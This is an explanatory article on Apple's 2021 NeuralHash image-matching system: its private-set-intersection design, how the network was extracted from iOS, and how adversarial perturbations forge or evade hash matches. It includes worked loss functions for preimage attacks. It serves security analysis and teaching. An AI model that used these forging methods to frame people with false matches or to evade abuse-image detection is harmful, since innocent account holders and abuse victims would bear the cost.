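# Hash collisions against Apple's NeuralHash image-matching system in 2021

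## What did Apple announce in August 2021, and what is a perceptual hash?

NeuralHash is an algorithm that Apple built to recognise copies of known images. On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos that customers upload to iCloud Photos, its online photo store. The announcement, *Expanded Protections for Children* (Apple, 2021), also covered warnings about explicit pictures in children's Messages accounts and new guidance in Siri and Search, neither of which involved NeuralHash. Apple planned to release all of it later that year, in the United States only. By 6 August, Apple was telling reporters that the photo check was not a backdoor (Gurman, 2021, *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn’t create a backdoor*). On 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar posted a copy of NeuralHash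 rebuilt from an iPhone operating system that Apple had already released. Another user soon produced two unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that the rebuilt copy was not the version it meant to use for the CSAM check (MacRumors, 2021, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*).

### Two kinds of hash

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with a list of hashes can check whether a file matches one of them without having the original files. This matters for CSAM because possessing the files is a crime. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit, holds a reference collection of these images. NCMEC was to give Apple the hashes but not the images.

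Most hashes in computing are cryptographic hashes. Changing one bit of a file changes its whole hash, which lets engineers check that a download arrived intact. But people who trade pictures can avoid a match by cropping a photo, resizing it or adding a filter, because the new hash will be unrelated to the old one, as New America pointed out in *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021).

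A perceptual hash gives copies of an image that look alike the same code or a similar one. Apple's example was a colour photo and a black-and-white version of it, which share a NeuralHash although the two files have little in common byte for byte. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, gives an altered copy a similar code, and the operator decides how similar two codes must be to count as a match. NeuralHash is designed to give an altered copy an identical code. Apple's scanning system depends on an exact match, as Educated Guesswork noted in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post on the first published collision.

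Neither algorithm judges what a picture shows, so an abuse image that is not on any list goes undetected. A parent's photo of a child in the bath is not supposed to match anything.

Collisions, meaning different images with the same hash, are unavoidable in principle. A NeuralHash has 96 bits, so there are 2<sup>96</sup> possible codes (about 8 followed by 28 zeros), and there are vastly more possible photos than that. With a cryptographic hash the hope is only that nobody can find a collision. With a perceptual hash it helps to keep several cases apart:

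- A **natural collision** is a pair of unaltered images that look different but share a hash by chance.
- A **forged collision** is a pair that share a hash because someone altered one of them on purpose.
- A **near-collision** is a pair that look different and whose hashes differ by less than a stated distance. This is the case that counts for PhotoDNA.
- **Evasion** is altering an image so that its hash no longer matches the original's, while it still looks much the same.

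Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel make the same distinction between natural and "non-natural" collisions in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. The distinction matters because anyone can estimate how common natural collisions are by hashing many ordinary photos, but a low rate is no evidence that forging a collision is hard.

The usual measure of distance between two binary hashes is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, use it as a share. For hashes of *k* bits,

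δ(H(x), H(y)) = (1/k) · Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|,

where hᵢ is the *i*-th bit. Two NeuralHashes that differ in 12 of their 96 bits are 0.125 apart.

### Forgery and evasion

A toy hash shows how the attacks work. It divides a greyscale picture into four squares and measures the brightness of each, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It then assigns 1 to each square brighter than the picture's average brightness and 0 to the rest.

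| Picture | Brightness of the four squares | Average | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on the list | 200, 130, 60, 50 | 110 | 1100 |
| Same photo, 10 levels brighter | 210, 140, 70, 60 | 120 | 1100 |
| Same photo, second square 30 levels darker | 200, 100, 60, 50 | 102.5 | 1000 |
| Unrelated photo | 130, 110, 125, 115 | 120 | 1010 |
| Unrelated photo, second square up 16, third down 11 | 130, 126, 114, 115 | 121.25 | 1100 |

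The brighter copy keeps the same code, as intended. Someone trying to evade the list darkens one square, which changes one bit of the code. A forger starts with the unrelated photo, whose code differs from the target's by two bits, and slightly adjusts the brightness of two squares until the codes match, though the photo still looks unrelated to a viewer.

With a cryptographic hash in place of the toy one, evasion would be trivial because altering a single pixel would change the code. Forgery would be practically impossible, since no small change to the image would bring the code any nearer to the target. The forger could only guess, and a 96-bit code would take too many guesses to be practical. Educated Guesswork's post on the collision makes this argument, saying that the two attacks "depend on opposed properties of the hash". Evasion needs a small change to the image that changes the code,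 while forgery needs a code that changes gradually, so that the attacker can see which changes bring it closer to the target and build on them.

Tuning the hash to reduce one problem therefore tends to worsen the other. Suppose the toy system also accepts codes that differ by one bit. The darkened copy matches again, but forging a match becomes easier, because brightening the second square alone gives 1110, which is one bit from the target. A hash can still have both problems. Struppek and colleagues managed both to force matches in NeuralHash and to prevent them.

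An attacker trying to evade detection needs a way to see whether the hash has changed, while a forger also needs the hash of at least one image on the list. Educated Guesswork expected some of these hashes to leak, since anyone who has both the algorithm and a listed image can compute its hash. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes another kind of forgery, in which an attacker alters an image before it enters the database so that its hash collides with that of a harmless picture the attacker wants flagged.

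Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the algorithm. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the inner workings of the hash function, while in a black-box attack, the attacker only submits images and reads the resulting hashes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well. Under that definition, someone who has extracted NeuralHash from a phone but doesn't have the photos Apple trained it on is carrying out a "gray-box" attack. The looser definition is more useful here because attacking the hash doesn't require those photos.

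### Adversarial examples

NeuralHash relies on a neural network, and researchers had known for years that people can fool neural networks with changes too small to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers mislabel pictures by adding a hardly perceptible pattern. They found the pattern by computing which change would most increase the network's error, and the same pattern could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a panda photo that a network labels correctly until someone alters it. The network then mislabels the photo, although the two versions look identical to a person.

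Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the large effect of such small changes mainly to networks behaving almost linearly. A colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels, the size NeuralHash works on, consists of 388,800 numbers. If the output is roughly a weighted sum of these numbers, random changes to them mostly cancel out, but changes that all push the sum the same way add up, even when each is tiny. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each number, and anyone who has the network can calculate it with the standard software for training networks.

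The same calculation that attackers use to make a classifier give a wrong label can also alter a picture to change its perceptual hash. It can move the hash towards a chosen code, which is forgery, or away from its current one, which is evasion.

### Apple's system, step by step

Apple designed the system but never deployed it. Under the design, child-safety organisations would first hash the images in their own collections. In its security threat review, Apple (2021) committed to keeping only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently. Apple would then scramble each hash with a secret key, a step called blinding, and ship the same table of blinded hashes to every customer in the world as part of the operating system. It would fill the empty places in the table with random values because, as Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side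 CSAM Scanning* explains, people could otherwise tell from the gaps which hashes were safe.

The phone computes a NeuralHash for each photo before uploading the photo to iCloud Photos. It doesn't hash photos that stay on the phone, so turning off iCloud Photos also turns off the check. This is called client-side scanning because the work happens on the user's own device before the upload.

**Blinded comparison.** The phone then compares the hash with the table by private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share while each keeps the rest of its list hidden. Here the lists are the hashes of the owner's photos and Apple's hashes of known CSAM. The software combines the photo's hash with the scrambled table entry it points to, which produces a key for encrypting some data about the photo. Apple can rebuild the key from its own secret only if the photo's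 hash is the one behind that entry. Otherwise the key is effectively random and Apple cannot decrypt the data. The phone's owner cannot see whether a photo matched, because the result depends on whether the data can be decrypted at Apple's end.

The encrypted data travel with the photo as a safety voucher, which contains the NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", a reduced version of the photo such as a low-resolution copy. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) describes two layers of encryption around them. The outer layer comes from the blinded comparison and opens only for a match. The inner layer uses a key that the phone generated, which is the same for all of its owner's photos and which Apple does not have.

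**The match threshold.** Each time an outer layer opens, Apple gets a fragment of the inner key. This is threshold secret sharing, a way to split a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of them will rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Apple's example splits a secret into a thousand shares, any ten of which can rebuild it. With a threshold of two, the secret could be the height at which a straight line crosses the left-hand edge of a sheet of graph paper, and each share would be one point on the line. A single point leaves every height possible, since a line through it can cross the edge anywhere, but two points fix the line. Higher thresholds use curves that bend more and so need more points to fix them.

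Apple announced an initial threshold of 30 matches on 13 August, MacRumors reported in *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple said it chose the number to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

Apple could still count how many outer layers had opened. To hide the number of real matches, the phone sometimes sends a synthetic voucher, a dummy whose outer layer always opens and whose key fragment is noise. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) gives an example in which Apple sees 95 vouchers open for one account, of which 25 are real matches and 70 are dummies. With a threshold of 30, Apple cannot rebuild the key or tell the real matches from the dummies. Apple concluded that its servers could not count an account's matches below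 the threshold. They could not get an exact count, but Educated Guesswork noted that they would still have an upper limit, and that anyone who knew how often phones send dummies could estimate the number.

Once an account passes the threshold, Apple can rebuild the inner key, then decrypt and view the visual derivatives of the matching photos. The inner key fits every voucher, but the outer layer stays locked for photos that did not match, so New America's explainer is wrong to say that all of the phone's vouchers become readable at this point. The voucher also doesn't give Apple a key to the full-size originals.

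Apple's servers next run a different perceptual hash on the visual derivatives and compare the results with the known CSAM again. Apple added this check to reject images altered to trigger false NeuralHash matches. Images that match again go to human reviewers at Apple. If the reviewers see CSAM, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The customer can appeal to have the account restored. Otherwise, the reviewers file no report and send the case to Apple's engineers.

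### What Apple was trying to do

Apple said it wanted to find collections of known CSAM in iCloud Photos while learning nothing about users' other pictures. Other companies, including Dropbox, Google and Microsoft, scanned unencrypted files on their own servers. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) called this a privacy risk for all users, since the company has to process every photo to find the few that match. Outsiders were still puzzled, because Apple could read the photos in iCloud at the time and so could have scanned them there too. Educated Guesswork speculated that Apple was planning to encrypt iCloud photos so that only their owners could read them, and wanted to be ready to address CSAM when it did.

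Decentralized Thoughts listed six requirements for the system and described them as conflicting. Four protect customers: Apple gets only hashes from NCMEC, learns nothing about photos that do not match, sees nothing until the threshold is reached, and almost never flags an innocent account. The other two protect the list by keeping customers from reading it and from finding out which of their photos matched. Turning off iCloud Photos was enough to evade the system, so Educated Guesswork argued that the whole design assumed nobody would try very hard to do so.

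The cryptography could meet most of these requirements, but only for hashes. Pinkas, who reviewed the design for Apple, said that flagging a hash not on the list was about as likely as an attacker guessing an encryption key. But if two different photos have the same NeuralHash, whether by chance or because someone made them match, the protocol treats them as one photo, and the phone sends Apple a valid match. Whether the same hash meant the same picture depended on the neural network alone. Apple could keep the list secret, but the network had to run on every customer's phone. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* observed that Apple's promise of outside verification relied on researchers being able to reverse-engineer that code.

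## How was NeuralHash extracted, and how does it compute a hash?

In August 2021 Apple described NeuralHash only in outline and did not publish its trained network, but its customers' phones already contained a copy. Asuhariet Ygvar found one in iOS 14.3, which Apple had released in December 2020, about eight months before it announced the photo check. The code had obfuscated class names, which gave no hint of what it did. Ygvar announced the find on Reddit, and iHorseHead, in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, copied the announcement to a MacRumors forum. In the Hacker News thread *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* (2021), one reader called the hidden code a Trojan horse, and another answered that developers often ship a feature switched off and turn it on later.

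### Getting the model out

The model consisted of four files in the Vision framework, Apple's library of image-analysis code. Three of them held the network's structure, the sizes of the arrays passed between its layers, and its weights (the numbers learned in training). The fourth held a matrix that the algorithm applies to the network's output.

*AppleNeuralHash2ONNX* (AsuharietYgvar, 2021) explained how to obtain the NeuralHash files. Anyone with a Mac running macOS 11.4 or later could copy them from a system folder. Copying them from an iPhone required jailbreaking it, which removes Apple's restrictions on access. Someone without an Apple device could download a recent iPhone operating system and unpack it on a Linux computer.

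Apple had compressed the structure and size files with LZFSE, which free tools can decode, and the weights needed no decoding, so none of this involved breaking encryption. Ygvar then used a script from TNN, a project of the Chinese company Tencent, to convert the network to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format that many machine-learning programs can read. A short Python program performed the remaining steps of the algorithm. Ygvar published the method but withheld the converted network "for obvious reasons", presumably because it belongs to Apple.

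Ygvar credited an earlier project, nhcalc, with uncovering the private interface that Apple's software uses to call NeuralHash. With nhcalc, a Mac owner could hash a picture using Apple's code, which is enough for a black-box attack. The conversion to ONNX also exposed every layer and weight, which a white-box attack requires. A commenter on Schneier's (2021) blog post, *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, missed this difference and argued that Ygvar had only built a harness for running Apple's binary code.

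Reports differ by a day on when Ygvar went public. Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* gives Wednesday, 18 August. The Verge, as quoted by OSNews, said Tuesday, and TechCrunch, as quoted by phaZed on a technicians' forum, said "last night". According to GitHub, Ygvar created the repository on Sunday, 15 August, but it seems to have attracted little notice before the Reddit post. By 08:43 UTC on 18 August (1:43 a.m. in California), a Hacker News reader was already asking how hard it would be to forge collisions. The post therefore probably went up overnight, on Tuesday evening for some Americans and on Wednesday by UTC, so 18 August is a reasonable date. The first published collision followed within hours.

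### Was it the real NeuralHash?

When a Reddit user asked how Ygvar could be sure of having found the right algorithm, Ygvar gave three reasons, which 9to5Mac's *Developer claims to have reverse-engineered Apple's CSAM detection* reprinted. The model's file names began with "NeuralHashv3b". The design matched Apple's description, in which a network produces N numbers and a further step turns them into M bits; in the extracted files, N was 128 and M was 96. Finally, the hash hardly changed when Ygvar resized or compressed a picture.

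The file names are good evidence. The other two reasons are weaker, since Apple had left N and M as letters and any decent perceptual hash survives resizing. A better test is whether the rebuilt algorithm gives the same results as Apple's own devices, and Ygvar listed the hashes of one image on four platforms. Counting the bits in which each pair differs gives this table:

| | iPad Pro | M1 Mac | iOS simulator | Ygvar's version |
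|---|---|---|---|---|
| **iPad Pro** | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| **M1 Mac** | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **iOS simulator** | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Ygvar's version** | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two unrelated 96-bit hashes would differ in about 48 bits. The hash from Ygvar's version was within one bit of the hash from the simulator, Apple's program for running iPhone software on a Mac, and was closer to the iPad's hash than the M1 Mac's was. The comparison used only one image, but a wrong algorithm would not have produced such a close match by chance.

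Apple did not dispute that the code was a NeuralHash. It told Motherboard that people on GitHub had analysed a "generic version" and that the final version for iCloud Photos would be different. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* likewise reported Apple as saying that the extracted version was not current and that it would not use it. (The names of the network's files did include the word "current".)

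If Apple had retrained the network, every hash would have changed, and images forged against the old version would probably have stopped matching. But the new network would also have had to run on customers' phones, where someone could extract it in the same way. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Motherboard that Apple might rework the function before launch, but that he expected any collisions in this version to exist in the final one too. Struppek and colleagues later reached a similar view, because an attacker who has the network can always calculate or approximate its gradients. Apple dropped the plan before a final version went into use, so nobody could test the prediction.

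### An algorithm that could not stay secret

Apple also told reporters that this part of the system was not meant to be secret. Five days before the extraction made news, Apple wrote in its threat review that NeuralHash, the match threshold and the code that compares photos would all ship inside the signed operating system, the same for every customer. Security researchers could therefore check that the software "behaves as described". Apple was responding to the fear that it might quietly compare people's photos with something other than the CSAM list, or send different software to selected customers.

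Apple moved the hashing onto the phone, which was unusual in the field. Caudill (2021) observed that CSAM scanning traditionally depends heavily on obscurity, and that Dropbox, for example, refuses to give meaningful details about how it scans files. A company that scans on its own servers can keep its methods secret. Apple gave up that protection in exchange for the claim that outsiders could verify the system.

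Publishing the algorithm of a well-designed cipher doesn't weaken it, because its security depends on the key. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, made a similar argument for Apple's design, telling Motherboard that the hash function did not need to remain secret because Apple's later checks would deal with false matches. His argument addresses forged matches but not evasion. The main defence against evasion suggested in Educated Guesswork was secrecy, but concealing NeuralHash would have undercut Apple's claims about verification. Apple obscured the class names and withheld the details, yet still invited inspection. Schneier, a security technologist, complained that Apple seemed to have considered the cryptography but not the "adversarial context of the system as a whole".

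### From a photo to 96 bits

The extracted algorithm computes a hash in six steps.

1. It converts the picture to red, green and blue values and resizes it to 360 by 360 pixels, squashing any photo that is not square.
2. It rescales each value from the usual range of 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. A value *p* becomes *p*/127.5 − 1, so black becomes −1 and full brightness becomes 1.
3. It runs the network on these numbers. The output is a feature vector *z*, a list of 128 numbers.
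4. It multiplies *z* by a fixed matrix *B* with 96 rows and 128 columns, which gives 96 new numbers: *y* = *Bz*.
5. It keeps only the signs. Bit *i* of the hash is 1 if *yᵢ* is positive and 0 if it is negative.
6. It packs the 96 bits together. People usually write the result as 24 hexadecimal digits, such as ab14febaa837b6c1484c35e6.

The network is a modified MobileNetV3, a design small enough to run quickly on a phone. Struppek and colleagues report that it has 1.8 million parameters, and Ygvar counted more than 200 layers. It is a convolutional network, so each of its main layers slides small filters across the picture and passes the results to the next layer. Filters in the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The 128 numbers at the end summarise the picture, but none has a label such as "beach"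 or "dog".

Each row of the matrix holds 128 weights, and multiplying the features by a row produces one weighted sum. The matrix's file name, "neuralhash_128x96_seed1.dat", suggests that Apple filled it with random numbers from a generator started at seed 1. If so, training shaped only the network, and the matrix divides up the network's output using random weights.

A commenter on Hacker News calculated that an average of 2<sup>3,110,304</sup> possible pictures of this size share each hash, although Apple's documentation described the hash as "a unique number specific to that image". Most of those pictures are meaningless noise, and the design relies on ordinary photographs rarely sharing a hash.

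### Training the network

The network's 128 output numbers are not much use for recognising copies until it has been trained. Struppek and colleagues describe Apple's training method as contrastive learning, in which the network learns from pairs of pictures. For each training photo, the software makes an altered copy, for instance by scaling or cropping it, and also selects a different picture. It runs all three through the network and adjusts the weights so that the photo and its copy produce similar feature vectors, while the photo and the other picture produce dissimilar ones. Nobody has to label the photos, because the software creates the matching pairs itself.

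Similarity here usually means the angle θ between two feature vectors *u* and *v*, measured by its cosine:

cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Doubling every feature changes neither the angle nor the hash, because the signs in step 5 stay the same.

A network trained this way learns to ignore the kinds of alteration it was trained on. Apple did not disclose which alterations it used, how strongly it applied them, or which photos it trained on, though it said the photos included no CSAM. Outsiders therefore had to test the system themselves, and Ygvar's first tests indicated that a hash tolerates resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. The cropping result conflicts with *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), an assessment Apple commissioned from a computer-vision professor.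 Forsyth wrote that simple operations such as resizing, cropping or compressing a picture would not change its fingerprint.

### Dividing lines

Steps 4 and 5 are a form of locality-sensitive hashing, a family of methods that tend to give nearby points the same code. Each row of the matrix defines a flat boundary through the space of features, and the sign of the weighted sum depends on which side of the boundary a picture falls. With 128 features, each boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line when there are only two features.

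Suppose a toy network gives each photo two features, *a* and *b*, and the toy hash uses three lines, one for each bit. The first bit is 1 when *a* − *b* is positive, the second when *a* + 2*b* is positive, and the third when *b* − 2*a* is positive.

| Picture | Features (*a*, *b*) | *a* − *b* | *a* + 2*b* | *b* − 2*a* | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street photo | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.76 | −0.62 | 110 |
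| Compressed copy of it | 0.59, 0.60 | −0.01 | 1.79 | −0.58 | 010 |
| Dog photo | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.30 | −1.60 | 110 |
| Compressed copy of it | 0.89, 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −1.56 | 110 |
| Beach photo | −0.70, 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 001 |

Compression lowers *a* by 0.01 and raises *b* by 0.02 for both the street photo and the dog photo. The dog photo is far from every line, so its hash doesn't change. The street photo is almost on the first line, so the shift moves it to the other side and flips its first bit. Its hash changes even though its direction changes by only about 1.5 degrees. Before compression, the street photo had the same hash as the dog photo, although their directions were more than 30 degrees apart.

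The real algorithm has 96 boundaries, so an accidental match between pictures as far apart as the street and the dog becomes very unlikely. The price is that a copy has 96 chances to fall on the wrong side of a boundary. If the boundaries point in random directions, each one separates two vectors with probability θ/180, where θ is the angle between them in degrees. Two vectors at right angles then differ in 48 bits on average. The chance that they agree in all 96 is

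(1 − θ/180)<sup>96</sup>.

The chance of an identical hash is about 59% at an angle of one degree and about 7% at five degrees. For nine copies in ten to keep the same hash, their features must stay within about 0.2 degrees of the original's. Recognising altered copies therefore depends entirely on the network mapping every copy to almost exactly the same direction.

The hash also retains some information about what the picture shows. Struppek and colleagues trained a simple second network to predict a photo's subject from its 96-bit hash alone. It predicted the correct class out of 1,000 4.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing, and the correct category out of 85 broader ones 8.8% of the time, against 1.2%. This accuracy is low, but they argued that a large set of hashes from one person could reveal what kinds of photos that person keeps.

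### Why devices disagree

The toy example also shows how two Apple devices can compute different hashes from the same file. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the answer. With three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Different chips do the sums in different orders and sometimes with different numbers of digits. Ygvar argued that such errors accumulate over NeuralHash's 200 or more layers, and that any that move a picture across a boundary flip a bit.

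A later check suggests that the number of layers is only part of the explanation. Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac running macOS 11.6 and rebuilt it in PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit that calculates gradients automatically. They then hashed 100,000 images with this version and with a separately extracted ONNX version. Only one of the 9.6 million bits differed, so two programs with the same 200 layers can evidently produce almost identical hashes. In Ygvar's table, the iPad's hash differs most from the others, while those from the other three platforms are within two bits of each other. One plausible cause is that mobile chips often run networks with 16-bit numbers (about three significant digits), while desktop software typically uses 32-bit numbers (about seven). Ygvar did not record which the iPad used.

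Apple's protocol requires an exact match, unlike systems that tolerate small differences between hashes. One wrong bit in the hash gives the wrong key, and the safety voucher stays locked. The error therefore leads to a missed match rather than a false accusation.

Several people found this hard to believe. Ygvar expected Apple to allow a few bits of difference. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also read Apple's documents as accepting near-collisions, which is hard to reconcile with how the protocol derives its keys. The developer Hector Martin, quoted in Tsai's *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), said it was trivial to prove that no perceptual hash can always give slightly altered copies the same code.

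Martin was right about the mathematics. If you turn one photo into another with a different hash by changing one pixel by one brightness level at a time, the hash must change at some step, and the pictures just before and after that step look identical.

Exact matching can still be useful because Apple was looking for collections and could tolerate missing some copies. Forsyth called the rate of missed matches "moderate" but thought the system nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many known images. If 60% of copies matched, a person with 100 listed images would produce about 60 matches, twice the initial threshold of 30, while a person with 40 would produce about 24 and go undetected.

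Differences between the hashes computed on different devices would still have caused some additional missed matches. Educated Guesswork considered this a minor operational problem and suggested two remedies. Apple could make every device compute the same hash, or it could put all the likely variants of each hash into the database. The second remedy works only if each hash has few likely variants. Covering every code within one bit of a hash takes 97 entries, but the iPad and M1 Mac hashes differed by nine bits, and covering every code within that distance takes about 1.4 trillion entries.

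A commenter on Hacker News proposed a separate table of hashes for each type of hardware. Child-safety organisations would have had to hash their collections again on every type, because Apple did not have the images. Another commenter guessed that hardware differences were why Apple had announced the photo check for iPhones and iPads but not for Macs, which used graphics chips from several manufacturers. The guess is reasonable, although Apple had also put the model on Macs.

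### Later copies

NeuralHash remained on Apple's devices after the company abandoned the photo check. For a study published in 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the network and the matrix from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and converted the network to ONNX, using tools that Ygvar and the developer of nhcalc had released in 2021. They report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what it now uses the algorithm for.

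They also found what appears to be a new version of NeuralHash on Macs. Apple has been shipping it since early 2024 without an official explanation, and it gave false matches at nearly the same rate as the old one. It may not be the "final version" Apple had in mind in 2021, but the result is some evidence for Green's expectation that a revised NeuralHash would keep the weaknesses of the one Ygvar extracted.

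## How can an unrelated image be given a chosen hash?

Ygvar's post let anyone run the extracted NeuralHash and follow every calculation inside it. Within hours Cory Cornelius, a research scientist at Intel Labs, asked other users of Ygvar's repository to check whether two pictures had the same hash. Lightrun's *Working Collision?* preserves his request. One picture was a photo of a beagle and the other was a grey image that looked like noise. Both had the hash 59a34eabe31910abfb06f308. Schneier reported "the first collision" before noon on 18 August.

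This was a forged collision, since Cornelius had made the grey image to produce it. It was not much use for framing anyone, because few people would save such a picture to their photo library. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, ran the pair through CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with words. CLIP matched the beagle photo with words about dogs and the grey image with words such as "generated". Schneier wrote that the next step would be to make innocuous images that NeuralHash classifies as prohibited.

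Innocuous-looking forgeries appeared within a day. Anish Athalye (2021) released *NeuralHash Collider*, a program that alters any picture until it has a chosen hash. The repository dates from 00:06 UTC on 19 August, which was still 18 August in America. Athalye's first example was a photo of a cat, visibly distorted but still recognizable as a cat, with the same hash as Cornelius's beagle picture. Other users contributed pairs, including a picture of Captain Picard from *Star Trek* altered to have the same hash as a picture of a *Star Wars* villain.

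### Why guessing fails

Suppose a forger hashes unrelated pictures one after another until one has a chosen hash. If all hashes are equally likely, this takes 2<sup>96</sup> tries on average, or about 2.5 trillion years at a billion tries a second. If any hash on a list of 20,580 would do, the search would still take about 120 million years at the same rate.

Finding any two pictures that share a hash is much easier, because each new picture can match any of the earlier ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel put the theoretical figure at 2<sup>48</sup> hashes, which the same computer could calculate in a little over three days. Some kinds of photo collide by chance far sooner. But the shared hash would almost certainly not be on Apple's list, so the pair would not trigger a match.

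A forger has to carry out a preimage attack, the search for an input with one particular hash. Ryan Duff, an iPhone security researcher, told Motherboard that Apple's algorithm looked "pretty susceptible to preimage attacks".

### Why following the gradient works

NeuralHash calculates 96 numbers, *y₁* to *y₉₆*, and keeps only their signs. A forger can see from the signs which bits are wrong, but not how close each one is to changing. The numbers themselves show how close, and they change smoothly as the pixels change. If a forger makes one pixel slightly brighter, the hash will probably stay the same, but all 96 numbers will shift a little, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each shift.

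The forger also has 388,800 pixel values to adjust and only 96 conditions to meet, one for the sign of each *yᵢ*. Tiny changes to many pixels can move a *yᵢ* across zero, for the same reason that they can fool an image classifier.

Even without the network, someone can see that the hash changes gradually as an image changes. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, blended pairs of photos and found that the hash shifted from one photo's code towards the other's roughly in proportion to the blend. They could make near-collisions this way, but found no exact ones.

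The sign step is an obstacle because its output is constant on either side of zero and jumps at zero. The software therefore calculates a gradient of zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Athalye's program replaces the sign step with a smooth function during the search, then uses the real step to check the result. Struppek and colleagues used a hinge loss, which is calculated from the numbers before the sign step.

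A loss is a single number that measures how far the current picture is from the goal. To write a hinge loss, let *tᵢ* be +1 if the target's bit *i* is 1 and −1 if it is 0. In its usual form the loss is then

L = Σ max(0, *m* − *tᵢyᵢ*),

with the sum taken over all 96 bits. The product *tᵢyᵢ* is positive when bit *i* is right and negative when it is wrong. The margin *m* is a small number that sets how far past zero each *yᵢ* has to go. A bit that is right by at least the margin adds nothing to the loss, so the search doesn't spend any of its changes pushing that bit further.

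The toy network from the previous section has two features and three bits, so we can work through it by hand. Its three numbers are *a* − *b*, *a* + 2*b* and *b* − 2*a*. Suppose a garden photo has the features (−0.20, 0.60) and therefore the hash 011, and the forger wants it to have the street photo's hash, 110. The margin is 0.1.

| | Features (*a*, *b*) | *a* − *b* | *a* + 2*b* | *b* − 2*a* | Hash | Loss |
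|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | −0.20, 0.60 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 011 | 0.90 + 0 + 1.10 = 2.00 |
| **After step 1** | 0.10, 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 011 | 0.40 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| **After step 2** | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 110 | 0 |

At the start, the first and third bits are wrong and the second is right. The first bit adds 0.1 + 0.80 to the loss and the third adds 0.1 + 1.00. As long as only these two bits add to the loss, it equals 0.2 − 3*a* + 2*b*, so it falls fastest when *a* rises by 3 for every 2 that *b* falls. Each step in the table is a tenth of that, raising *a* by 0.3 and lowering *b* by 0.2.

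After the first step the hash is still 011, so a forger who could see only hashes would see no progress. But the loss has dropped from 2.00 to 0.70, so the forger knows to continue in the same direction. The second step corrects both bits.

In the real attack, the forger can change the features only by changing the pixels. The software works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find how each pixel affects the loss. It then changes all the pixels slightly, runs the new picture through the network and repeats the calculation. Because a real network isn't a simple sum, the best direction changes along the way and the search takes many more steps.

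### Keeping the picture recognisable

Minimising the hinge loss alone can produce something like Cornelius's grey image, because nothing in the loss depends on how the picture looks. Struppek and colleagues added a penalty based on structural similarity (SSIM), a score of how alike two images look. Schematically, the search minimises

L + λ · (1 − SSIM),

where λ sets how much appearance counts relative to the hash. For an original with average brightness μ and variance σ², and an altered copy with average μ′ and variance σ′²,

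SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2*s* + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)].

Here *s* is the covariance, which measures how much the two pictures lighten and darken in the same places, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Programs usually average the scores of many small patches. Identical pictures score 1. If the original's average brightness is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a copy that is 0.1 brighter everywhere scores about 0.976.

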